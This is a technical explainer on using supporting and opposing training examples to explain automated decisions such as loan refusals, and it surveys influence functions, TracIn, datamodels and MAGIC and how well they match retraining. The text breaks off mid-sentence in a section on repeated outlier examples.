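# Supporting and opposing training examples as explanations of automated decisions

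## What does it mean to explain a decision by the training examples for and against it?

Example-based explanation explains a particular decision by a machine-learning model by pointing to cases in the data it learned from. For example, a lender might train a model on records of past loans and how they turned out, then apply it to new applicants. When the model refuses an applicant, part of the explanation is that some past loans raised its score for refusing that applicant and others lowered it.

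Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, note that the builders of a system want explanations to show whether it works as intended, while a person subject to its decisions may be more concerned with "Am I being treated fairly?" or with what to do differently next time. Past cases seem promising for answering the fairness question, since people often judge their treatment by comparing it with someone else's.

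*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, covers several ways to pick the cases: similar examples, counterfactuals (real cases in which a difference changed the outcome), semi-factuals (real cases in which a difference did not change it), influential instances, prototypes and concepts. Supporting and opposing examples are influential instances, which means they are chosen for their effect on the model, and most of the confusion about them comes from forgetting this.

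### Training, loss and effect

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For each past case, the model assigns a probability to each possible outcome. The lower the probability it gives the recorded outcome, the larger the loss. With the common logarithmic loss, a probability of 0.9 for the recorded outcome gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The algorithm looks for the parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) that minimize the average loss over all the training cases. So every training case has some influence on the parameters, and through them on every later decision.

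To measure a training example's effect on a model, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how the model's predictions would change without that example. The decision is the output the model gave for the new case, right or wrong. A supporting example is a training example whose presence makes the model favour that decision more, and an opposing example is one whose presence makes the model favour it less. An example's influence is the estimated change in the output from removing the example or giving it more weight. How to estimate influence without retraining the model each time is a separate subject.

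Training examples can favour a decision to varying degrees. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, interpret a positive score as an estimate that removing the example from training would lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative score as an estimate that removing it would raise that confidence. The prediction itself may well stay the same.

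Researchers use different terms for supporting and opposing examples. In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call the supporting ones "proponents" or "excitatory examples" and the opposing ones "opponents" or "inhibitory examples". Others call them "helpful" and "harmful", but these terms are confusing whenever the model is wrong.

### Five past borrowers

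A hypothetical lender uses a model that adds up signed contributions from five past cases and refuses a loan if the sum is positive. For one applicant, the sum is +0.5, so the model refuses the loan.

| Past case | Contribution | Role | Sum without it | Decision without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.9 | supporting | −0.4 | approve |
| B | +0.6 | supporting | −0.1 | approve |
| C | +0.3 | supporting | +0.2 | refuse |
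| D | −0.8 | opposing | +1.3 | refuse |
| E | −0.5 | opposing | +1.0 | refuse |

This is less of a toy than it looks. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a neural network's score for a class, just before the network turns scores into probabilities, is a sum with one signed term for each training example. (The theorem requires a penalty on large weights in the last layer, and training that has settled.)

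In this simplified example, taking A out of the lender's data removes A's number and leaves the other four unchanged. In most real models, retraining without A would also change what B contributes. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related training examples can have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects, so we shouldn't expect the contributions in real cases to add up this neatly.

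### Effect, label and similarity

Each past borrower has an effect on the new decision, a label (the recorded outcome, such as "defaulted" or "repaid") and some degree of similarity to the new applicant. Defaulters do not necessarily support refusal, good payers do not necessarily oppose it, and the borrowers most like the applicant do not necessarily have the largest effect. Readers therefore cannot tell from the +0.6 next to B whether B repaid the loan or resembles the applicant.

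Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, make the point explicitly: influence carries no information about an example's class and is "agnostic" to its similarity to the new case. Their method sorts examples by effect and label together, which gives four groups. For a refused applicant they would look like this:

- Defaulters who support the refusal. The applicant looks like them.
- Good payers who also support it, by contrast. They taught the model what a sound borrower looks like, and the applicant looks different.
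- Good payers who oppose the refusal, because the applicant looks like them.
- Defaulters who oppose it. They share the label that goes with refusal, but the applicant does not look like them, and that counts against putting the applicant in their class.

The last group is surprising, but it occurs in real data. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and traced its output for an image of a 7. Many of the training images that made "7" less probable were themselves 7s. One of them had this effect because it was so different in the model's terms. A cruder calculation, which left out how the rest of the training data limits a change in the parameters, wrongly made every 7 helpful and every 1 harmful. *Understanding Instance-based Interpretability of Variational Auto-Encoders* (2021) reports a looser parallel in image-generating models, where about 40% of the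 strongest opponents of a test digit showed the same digit. Those models learned without labels, though, so an opponent there makes the test image itself less likely, not its classification.

The three properties agree more closely in some models than in others. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that were trained on 900 images each of dogs and fish, and that both correctly recognised the same photograph of a fish. For a support vector machine that used raw pixel distances, nearby fish were mostly helpful and dogs mostly harmful, as one would expect. For a neural network, images from either class could help or harm, and some of the most helpful were dogs that the network represented very differently from the fish.

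Similarity deserves particular suspicion because it is easy to compute. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe case-based methods that use the trained model to measure distance and show people the nearest training cases. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the same approach for a large language model called Steerling, where attribution means retrieving the training passages whose internal representations are closest to the output. Its developers state that they do not estimate the causal effect of removing a passage, because the calculation is intractable at their scale. Such retrieval can find a plausible source for a statement, but it does not show whether the passage supported the output, opposed it or made no difference. It leaves out the weights in the sum that Yeh and colleagues derived, where each training example's similarity to the new case is multiplied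 by a weight that comes from training and can be large, tiny or negative.

### The decision given, not the correct answer

Measuring a training example's effect on the model's decision is the same as measuring its effect on the correct answer, provided the model is right. The two measurements differ when the model is wrong, and the terms "helpful" and "harmful" are then misleading.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, show a handwritten 4 that their model classified as a 2. The ten most influential training images included six 2s with similar shapes, which they call harmful, and three 4s, which they call helpful. Those terms are right if the aim is accuracy. But the six 2s support the model's answer and the three 4s oppose it, so someone who asks why the model answered "2" needs to see the 2s.

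A hospital example from Koh and Liang has the same structure. They took records of 20,000 diabetic patients and removed most of the children who had not returned to hospital, so that three of the four remaining children had been readmitted. The resulting model misjudged many children. For one of them, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three readmitted children supported the model's wrong decision, so they were harmful to accuracy, while the fourth was helpful because it opposed that decision.

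Influence can be measured on the decision the model actually made, even if that decision was wrong. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the label attached to the new case "need not be" its true one, and Han and colleagues define their loss on the model's actual prediction. For two possible outcomes and logarithmic loss, Nematov and colleagues prove that switching from one outcome to the other reverses the sign of every example's influence and rescales all the scores by the same factor, so the top supporters become the top opponents. This result does not carry over to three or more outcomes, because an example might lower the probability of the decision and raise that of a third outcome without making the correct answer more likely.

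A method can look useless if its examples are scored for or against the wrong answer. In *Model-Agnostic Explanations using Minimal Forcing Subsets*, Han and Ghosh (2020) picked an applicant from real home-equity credit data who had good credit but whom the classifier had confidently marked as bad. Influence functions returned only people with good credit as supporting examples, and these "do not explain how the mistake is made". Han and Ghosh count this against influence functions, but it may only reflect the choice of reference answer. If they scored examples by their support for the true label, good-credit cases should rank highest. Their own method, which starts from the classifier's actual output, showed the applicant surrounded by bad-credit cases.

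The ambiguity remains. Bacha and George's *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) described a supporting example as one that pushes the prediction "toward the correct label". Readers of a list of supporting examples should first check which answer the scores refer to.

### Examples and input features

The more familiar kind of explanation lists the parts of the input that affected the decision. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that their short credit history counted heavily against them. Pointing to a training example, such as borrower A, instead explains where the model learned to treat a short credit history as a bad sign.

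Han and colleagues show the difference with a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It correctly judged that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary." Highlighting single words in that pair explains little. The strongest supporting training examples were not about managers or secretaries. One paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". Their main similarity to the test case was that the second sentence reused the words of the first, which suggests that the model may have been relying on overlap between words rather than on meaning.

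Bacha and George observe that flagging a training image as influential doesn't show which part of it mattered, just as a map highlighting a zebra's stripes doesn't show whether the model learned stripes from zebras or from some unrelated pattern. Similarly, an applicant who sees borrower A's file still has to guess what about A mattered.

### Enough, indispensable, and rather than what?

In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) call necessity and sufficiency "the building blocks of all successful explanations". They are discussing input features, but the ideas also apply to training examples.

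A set of examples is sufficient if it yields the decision, and checking whether it does is a reproduction test. A, B and C add up to +1.8, which yields a refusal. A alone, at +0.9, and even C alone, at +0.3, also yield a refusal, which suggests that sufficiency is easy to achieve when the opposing examples are left out. When D and E are included, the supporting examples must total more than 1.3, so A and B are sufficient at 1.5, but A and C are not at 1.2.

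An example is necessary if the decision changes without it. A flip set is a set of training examples whose removal would have changed the decision, and Han and Ghosh look for the smallest one. In the lender's data, A is a flip set by itself and so is B, but C is not, because the model refuses with or without it. So C is unnecessary when the others are present, though it is sufficient on its own. A similar distinction applies to explanations by input features. According to *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), counterfactual explanations focus on whether a feature is necessary, while other methods tend to focus on whether it is sufficient.

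A contrastive explanation gives the reason the model made this decision rather than a particular alternative, called the foil. Watson and colleagues suggest that a loan applicant probably cares more about why her credit score falls below a threshold such as 700 than about why it has its exact value. The obvious foil for the refused borrower is approval, and the five cases, which total 1.8 for refusal and 1.3 against, apply directly to that contrast. If the lender could also offer a smaller loan, an example that opposes refusal would no longer automatically favour approval, and the applicant would have to specify which foil she means.

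These ideas can conflict. Suppose the lender shows the applicant only B and D, and truthfully tells her that B raised the score for refusal, D lowered it, and the model would have approved the loan without B. That seems an informative answer to "why refusal rather than approval?" But B and D alone add up to −0.2, so a model with only those two cases would have approved the loan. A model with only A and D, which add up to +0.1, would have refused it.

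It is debatable whether an explanation must pass the reproduction test for its contrast to have any value. One argument for requiring this is that if the examples do not yield the decision, the contrast between them leaves out whatever settled it. But the applicant asked what separated refusal from approval, and one could argue that B is a true answer to her question even though B alone could not have outweighed D.

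## How is a training example's effect calculated, and how accurate is the result?

The direct way to calculate a training example's effect is to delete the example, train the model again in the same way, and compare the new output with the old one. This method, called leave-one-out retraining, closely follows the definition of a supporting example, but it requires one full training run per example. A lender with 20,000 past borrowers and a model that trains in an hour would need over two years of computing time, and would have to start again whenever it updated the model.

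So almost everyone estimates the effect instead. The methods differ in what they assume, how much computation they need and, less obviously, what quantity they estimate. For a list of examples for and against a decision, the sign of the estimate matters most. If the sign is wrong, an applicant will read that a past borrower's case hurt her when it helped, whereas an estimate of half the true size still puts that case on the correct side of the list.

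### Influence functions

Koh and Liang estimate the effect of deleting a training example with a method from robust statistics, the study of how much a few data points can change a result. Without deleting the example, they calculate how the trained parameters would respond to a tiny change in its weight in training, then extrapolate to deletion.

The calculation needs a gradient and a Hessian. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures curvature. A small change to the training data moves the parameters further in directions where the curvature is low, because the other examples constrain them less there.

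Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$ with parameters $\theta$, and $R(\theta)$ for the average loss over all $n$ training examples.

1. Training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ at which $R$ is lowest, so the gradient of $R$ is zero there.
2. Give $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. Training now minimizes $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$, and the lowest point moves to $\hat\theta+\Delta$.
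3. The gradient of this new total must be zero at the new lowest point. Replacing each gradient by its straight-line approximation around $\hat\theta$ gives $[H+\epsilon\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)]\,\Delta\approx-\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian.
4. For tiny $\epsilon$, the term $\epsilon\nabla^2L$ is negligible beside $H$. Without it, $\Delta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.
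5. Each example has weight $1/n$ in the average, so deleting $z$ means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. The parameters then move by about $\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.
6. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on the new case turns the move in the parameters into a change in that loss:

$$\text{change on removal}\approx\tfrac1n\,\nabla L(z_{\text{new}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

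If the loss on the new case is calculated against the model's decision, a positive result means that deleting $z$ would make that decision less probable, so $z$ supports it. Koh and Liang's score has the opposite sign because it measures the effect of adding weight to $z$. Han and colleagues reverse the sign, so a positive score marks a supporting example in their work.

The derivation assumes that the average loss is smooth and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and that training has reached that point. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions, but neural networks generally don't. The Hessian of a large network is also too large to build easily, since a million parameters give it a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by solving for $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{new}})$ once, through repeated approximation. Each training example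 then needs only its own gradient and one multiplication.

### Three data points

The approximation is easy to check on a model with one parameter. Suppose we fit $y=\theta x$ by least squares to three past cases, P = (1, 1), Q = (2, 2) and R = (1, 3). The best slope is $\sum xy/\sum x^2=8/6$, or 1.333. Suppose also that the model approves a new case if its prediction is at least 1.2. It predicts 1.333 for a case with $x=1$, so it approves that case.

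| Deleted case | New prediction | Exact change | Influence estimate | Decision | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (1, 1) | 1.400 | +0.067 | +0.056 | approve | opposing |
| Q (2, 2) | 2.000 | +0.667 | +0.222 | approve | opposing |
| R (1, 3) | 1.000 | −0.333 | −0.278 | refuse | supporting |

The estimates use half the squared error as the loss, so the gradient for each case is $x(\theta x-y)$, which gives 0.333 for P, 1.333 for Q and −1.667 for R. The Hessian is the average of $x^2$, which is 2. Dividing each gradient by $n$ times the Hessian, which is 6, gives the estimates in the table. Only R supports the approval, and deleting R reverses the decision.

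The estimates for P and R are about right, but the one for Q is a third of the true value. The error comes from step 4 of the derivation, which drops the change in curvature caused by removing a case. The influence function therefore divides by 6, the sum of $x^2$ over all three cases. Q contributes 4 of that 6, so the correct divisor after removing Q is 2. For P and R the correct divisor is 5, so dividing by 6 causes only a small error. Keeping the dropped term makes all three estimates exact, because squared error has no higher-order terms.

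Statisticians call Q's share of the curvature, here 4/6, its leverage. In a file of 20,000 borrowers, a typical borrower has almost no leverage, but an unusual one can have a lot. Unusual borrowers also tend to appear near the top of an influence ranking. The four children in Koh and Liang's hospital data probably had high leverage, since the model had almost no other data from which to learn how being a child should affect its predictions.

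The error also affects the order of the examples. R has the largest estimated effect, but Q actually moves the prediction twice as far as R does. The error could also change the decision. With a threshold of 1.05, the approval would stand under the estimated prediction without R (1.056) but be overturned under the exact one (1.000).

The signs are all correct because, in least squares with any number of parameters, the estimate for deleting one example equals the exact change multiplied by one minus that example's leverage. The estimate therefore always has the correct sign but understates the size of the change. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for neural networks.

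### Adding up the training run

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents TracIn, a method that goes back over the training run instead of using the Hessian. Most models learn in small steps, each of which adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on a few training examples. Each step also raises or lowers the loss on the new case, and TracIn credits that change to the examples in the step. In the ideal version, the credits add up exactly to the total fall in the loss on the new case between the start and end of training.

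For a small step, the credit is approximately the step size times the dot product of the loss gradients for the training example and the new case. The product is positive when the same change to the parameters would reduce both losses. Replaying every step would be impractical, so Pruthi and colleagues calculate the products at a few saved checkpoints and add them up. This requires the checkpoints, the step sizes, and a few gradients per training example. The ideal version also assumes that each step uses one example, with no momentum. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this unrealistic because such training would be far too slow.

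P, Q and R show how different this quantity is from a deletion effect. Start at $\theta=0$ and let every step add $0.1\,x(y-\theta x)$ for each case. Crediting each case with its pushes on the prediction (rather than on a loss, to keep the arithmetic short) gives:

| Case | Total push after three steps | Total push after seven steps |
|---|---|---|
| P | +0.11 | −0.01 |
| Q | +0.43 | −0.05 |
| R | +0.71 | +1.39 |
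| Prediction | 1.25 (approve) | 1.33 (approve) |

After three steps, all three cases count as supporting the approval because each raised the prediction from zero. After seven steps, P and Q count as opposing it, although the decision is the same and the prediction has barely changed. If training continues, R counts as increasingly supporting the approval and P and Q as increasingly opposing it, even though the model no longer changes.

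The same reversal appears when the model is retrained, so it isn't caused by an error in the calculation. Three training steps without Q end at 0.98, which is a refusal, so Q supports approval in the three-step model. Whether an example supports a decision depends on when training stopped as well as on the data.

Pruthi and colleagues argue that deletion is a worse measure than TracIn when the data contain copies. Deleting one of two identical borrowers changes little because the other remains, so both get deletion scores near zero, even though together they may have determined the decision. They have a point, but an applicant who reads "supporting" will probably think that the decision depended on that borrower, which TracIn does not measure.

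### Predicting the output from the data

To build a datamodel, researchers train the model on many random subsets of the data, record its output for the new case each time, and fit a formula that predicts the output based on which examples were in the subset. The formula is usually linear and gives each example one weight, which is positive if including the example tends to raise the output. Datamodels need no calculus and no bowl-shaped loss, but they require many training runs and assume that one number can describe an example's effect regardless of which other examples are present. This assumption fails in the small example, where adding Q to a dataset that contains only R lowers the prediction from 3 to 1.4, but adding it to one that contains only P changes nothing.

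TRAK is designed to make the same kind of prediction with far fewer runs. According to *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026), TRAK treats the trained network as if it were linear in its parameters and compresses each example's gradient with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products. The user averages the result over several trained models. The method depends on how well a linear model approximates the network near the end of training.

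*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) is the most accurate of these methods so far. It builds on recent techniques for differentiating through training. It treats the whole training run as one function that takes a weight for every example and returns the model's output on the new case. It then works backwards through every training step to calculate how the output changes with each weight. This gives the influence function exactly, without assuming that training reached a minimum.

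MAGIC requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights don't change the output abruptly, and many standard training routines don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom work around this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, so the calculation leaves out the data from those steps. Explaining each decision takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. On a standard image task, MAGIC took 15 minutes for one test image, and TRAK took 20 to 100 times as long. For thousands of decisions TRAK is faster, because its computation hardly grows with the number of cases. A lender could use MAGIC to explain one disputed refusal, but using it for a routine letter to every applicant would take too much computation.

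Even an exact influence function gives only the slope at the current weights. It would still estimate Q's effect on the fully trained three-point model as +0.222, when the true effect is +0.667. MAGIC works well on large datasets partly because no single image in them has as much leverage as Q.

### How closely do the estimates match retraining?

Researchers usually measure accuracy by the correlation between estimated and actual effects. Pearson's correlation compares their values, and Spearman's compares only their order. Both range from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

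The first results were encouraging. For logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the 500 largest estimates closely matched the actual changes after retraining. They also tested a small neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished converging, and retrained it from its existing parameters, not from scratch. For the 100 most influential images, the Pearson correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86.

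Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* and got much worse results. For each network, they took one test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss. They then picked the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained the network, leaving out one of those images each time. The Spearman correlations below come from networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

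| Network | Images | Highest-loss test image | Median-loss test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | digits | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | digits | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| ResNet-50 | digits | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The median column matters more for explanation because most people who ask for one have received an ordinary decision, whereas the highest-loss images are the model's worst mistakes.

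Training choices mattered too. In a tiny network where Basu and colleagues could calculate the Hessian exactly, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it, so approximating the Hessian can't be the whole problem. On the larger networks the pattern was less tidy, and for VGG13 on CIFAR-10 the highest-loss result was better without weight decay. For the small digit network, estimates for the top-ranked training images were much more accurate than those for images further down the ranking, which is some comfort to anyone who shows only the top few. (Their text also gives the deletion formula without its minus sign. Anyone who copied it would swap the supporting and opposing examples.)

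Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, went back over these experiments, starting with models that do meet the convexity assumption, and examined the procedures for validating influence estimates as well as the estimates. The most developed reply, though, is that retraining was the wrong yardstick. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts:

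- **Starting point.** Influence functions describe a small move away from the trained parameters. Retraining from scratch starts somewhere random and may settle in a different minimum.
- **Damping.** To make the Hessian invertible, users add a constant to it, which acts like a leash on the parameters.
- **Unfinished training.** Most networks stop short of a minimum, so extra training changes them even if nobody deletes anything.
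- **Straight-line approximation.** This is the error that spoiled the estimate for Q.
- **Solver error.** The software solves the equations only approximately.

Across tasks from regression to language modelling, the starting point, damping and unfinished training caused most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues argue that these are not errors, because influence functions closely approximate a different quantity: the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions close to what they were. They call this the proximal Bregman response function. When influence functions are compared with it, only the straight-line and solver errors remain, and in most networks these were at least ten times smaller than the other sources of mismatch.

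This is a good defence of the mathematics, and it may be enough for finding mislabelled data, but it is less useful to a loan applicant. "Without borrower B, we would have approved your loan" is a claim about retraining. The prediction-constrained version is closer to "if we made this finished model forget B and otherwise behave as before, its prediction would shift away from refusing you". That is true of the model, but it doesn't tell the applicant what would have happened if B had never been in the training data.

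The damping constant is chosen for numerical convenience, but it can also determine whether an example is listed as supporting or opposing. As the constant grows, the Hessian matters less and the estimate approaches a plain dot product of gradients. In Koh and Liang's digit experiment, that kind of crude calculation made every 7 appear helpful and every 1 appear harmful.

An outside auditor may not be able to retrain the model. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, consider someone who has the finished model and the data but not the training algorithm. They propose a different standard, which is to train the finished model a little further with and without the example and average the difference over random orderings of the data. Plain gradient products matched this standard well at first but less well as the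 extra training went on. Influence functions were more consistent but never as accurate as gradient products were at their best. This standard measures how sensitive the finished model is to the example now, which is a weaker claim than saying what the example contributed during the original training.

### Randomness in training

Even retraining a network from scratch without an example doesn't give a single value for that example's effect. Networks start from random parameters and train on their data in random order, so two runs on identical data can lead to different decisions about the same applicant. Some of the apparent effect of deleting an example is therefore due to this randomness.

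Basu and colleagues had this problem on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, where correlations were below 0.15 for both test images they tried. When they trained the original model for two more passes without deleting anything, the loss on one of those images fell by 0.679. The effect of deleting a single training photograph would be hard to detect against a change that large.

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compares how much a model's output varies with the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run) and with the data subset. The ratio of seed variance to subset variance was 0.19 for a language task called QNLI, 0.39 for a language model trained on Wikipedia text, and 3.43 for CIFAR-10. By the paper's formula, a perfect method tested on CIFAR-10 would show a Pearson correlation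 of only about 0.47 with one retraining per subset, and about 0.77 with five. Some of the poor scores in this literature must therefore be due to noise in the retraining results used to test the methods.

Those ratios are for whole subsets. Deleting a single example changes the data far less, but the seed noise is just as large, so the ratio for single examples must be much worse.

One way to handle this randomness is to average over many training runs, so that a supporting example is one that supports the decision in a typical model trained on these data. The other is to fix the seed and measure the example's effect on one particular model, as Ilyas and Engstrom do. The applicant's refusal came from one particular model, so fixing the seed seems to fit her question better. Still, if borrower B supports her refusal under one shuffle of the data and opposes it under another, she might fairly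 wonder how much B affected the decision.

### Groups

Most current tests delete many examples at once, which produces an effect large enough to see above the noise. The standard test is the linear datamodeling score. The tester draws random subsets of a fixed size, retrains the model on each (often with five seeds), and uses an attribution method to predict the output for each subset, usually by adding up the scores of its members. The score is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test cases. A hundred subsets with five seeds each require 500 training runs, though Vary and colleagues' corrections for noise reduce the number of retrainings by a factor of two to five.

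On this test, MAGIC scored 0.96 when Ilyas and Engstrom deleted random 1% portions of CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On a language model with two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they deleted more, up to 20% of the data. Part of the gap between MAGIC and the earlier methods may reflect the choice of target, since TRAK aims to predict the average model and the test used models with a fixed seed. These results are still the best evidence that an influence function can be accurate for a modern network.

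Adding up the scores of individual examples can underestimate their combined effect. Deleting both P and Q leaves only R and raises the prediction by 1.667, but their exact separate effects add up to 0.733, and their influence estimates to 0.278. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order correction for such cases, which improved the match with retraining for linear models. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a group by how much uncertainty about the new case would increase without it, so that near-duplicates aren't counted twice. But its score for a single example has no sign, so it can show that a borrower mattered but not whether that borrower raised or lowered the prediction.

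Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, came closest to testing both ends of a ranking. They trained a model for tabular data on 5,000 synthetic tasks, ranked the tasks by their influence on its performance on real datasets, and retrained it without some of them. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Deleting the top 5% of tasks lowered ROC-AUC by 0.013, compared with 0.002 ± 0.004 for deleting a random 5%. Deleting the bottom 5% raised it by 0.003.

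Both changes go in the predicted direction. Deleting the top tasks lowered performance clearly more than deleting random tasks did, but the gain from deleting the bottom tasks is small enough to be due to chance. If this pattern is general, which one experiment can't establish, lists of supporting examples deserve more trust than lists of opposing ones. TracIn and TRAK separated top tasks from random ones less well than influence functions did. The experiment also measured average performance rather than a single decision.

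### Single examples and their signs

These explanations consist of individual training examples, so accuracy tests on single examples matter most, but there are few of them. In *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran one for methods that estimate an example's effect by tracking the training run. They removed one example from one training step, replayed the rest of the run, and compared the actual change with the estimate. This test doesn't show what would happen if the example were left out of the whole run, but it does isolate the effect of removing it from that step.

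The main cause was a mismatch in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps. TracIn and similar methods are designed for plain gradient descent, while most current models use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. For a small image network with a high learning rate, an estimate that assumed plain descent had a Spearman correlation of 0.015 with the true effects. Deng and colleagues' version for AdamW raised that only to 0.09. With a learning rate a hundred times lower, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.79. The AdamW version reached 0.73 to 0.84 for GPT-2, a small language model, and 0.28 to 0.67 for a Llama model with a billion parameters. Whoever chooses the learning rate therefore also affects, probably without knowing it, how well the model's decisions can later be explained by its training steps.

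Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the top-ranked examples are relevant. They removed from a corpus every sentence they could find with a given grammatical construction, trained language models with and without those sentences, and kept the test cases that only the full model got right. They then measured the share of the ten most influential sentences that contained the construction. With the best method, it was 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", about half for two other constructions, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself", for which an ordinary keyword search scored 100%.

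For facts, the share was at most 35%. One reason was that the method scaled all gradients to the same length, which favoured fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Many of the misses were indirectly relevant, just as "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model with "the boy hurt himself", so these percentages aren't error rates. Sindlinger and colleagues trained with a single seed, and they tested whether examples were relevant but not whether they supported or opposed the output.

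Hardly any of these studies report how often the sign is right, and a correlation doesn't measure this. Subtracting 0.7 from each of the exact effects of deleting P, Q and R (+0.067, +0.667 and −0.333) keeps their order, so Spearman's correlation with the true effects is 1, but all three cases now seem to support the approval. The linear datamodeling score misses the same error. Its subsets are all the same size, so shifting every example's score by the same amount shifts every prediction equally and doesn't change the result.

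Finding mislabelled data is another popular test, but it is no better for this purpose. Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and found over 80% of the altered images in the top fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with under half for influence functions. That ranking uses each example's influence on itself, which in TracIn is a sum of squares and can never be negative, so a method could pass the test even if it misplaced every opposing example.

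As a rough guide, if true and estimated effects follow a joint bell curve centred on zero, a correlation of 0.25 means that the estimate has the correct sign for 58% of examples, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A correlation of 0.5 gives 67%, 0.86 gives 83% and 0.96 gives 91%. Real effects are less evenly spread, with a few large ones and many near zero. Estimates should get the sign of the large effects right more often than these figures suggest, and those are the effects that people see. But picking the largest estimates out of thousands also picks out the largest errors.

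Nautival's software records gradients during training and adds only 2.6% to the training time of a billion-parameter model, so computing time is becoming less of an obstacle to calculating a training example's effect. But on a sentiment task with a smaller language model, Nautival could not distinguish the results of any method he tried from noise.

For penalized logistic regression, the estimated effects of the leading examples probably have the right sign, and many lenders use models of roughly that kind. For a deep network, it would be rash to label a borrower's file "supporting" or "opposing" based on an estimate alone. An explanation shows only a few examples, so the lender can check those directly by retraining the model without each one. For ten borrowers and ten seeds, this takes 110 runs, including the ten with nobody deleted, compared with 20,000 for the whole file. If a borrower's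 effect changes sign from seed to seed and averages close to zero, the lender has no good grounds for labeling that borrower either way.

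## Do the examples selected as supporting reproduce the decision?

An applicant can read perhaps ten past cases, so a lender with 20,000 borrowers on file has to leave out nearly all of them. Most systems show the ten with the highest scores. That often makes a poor list even if every score is accurate, because the same few odd borrowers rank highest for every applicant, or because the ten are nearly identical.

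### Why the same outliers keep coming up

An influence score combines the new case's gradient with the change a training example causes in the model's parameters. The size of that change does not depend on the new case. If the model fits an example badly, because someone recorded the wrong label or because the case is unusual, the example's gradient is usually large and it strongly affects almost every prediction.

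In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) found the five strongest supporting examples for each of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The resulting 50,000 selections included only 4,984 different training images, and the model assigned the recorded labels of these images an average probability of 0.27.

Another of their models classifies surnames by language of origin. It classified "Vasyukov" as Russian, and the top supporting examples were Russian names that the model had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Bakai". These names probably support the decision, since each pushes the model towards answering "Russian". But they would do so for almost any Russian name, so they explain little about why the model classified "Vasyukov" as Russian.

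RelatIF gives every example the same budget for changing the model. Changing the weight of example $z$ by $\epsilon$ moves the parameters a distance of about $|\epsilon|$ times $\|H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\|$. If no move may be longer than $\delta$, the largest allowed $\epsilon$ is $\delta$ divided by that length. The budget $\delta$ is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect the ranking, which depends only on

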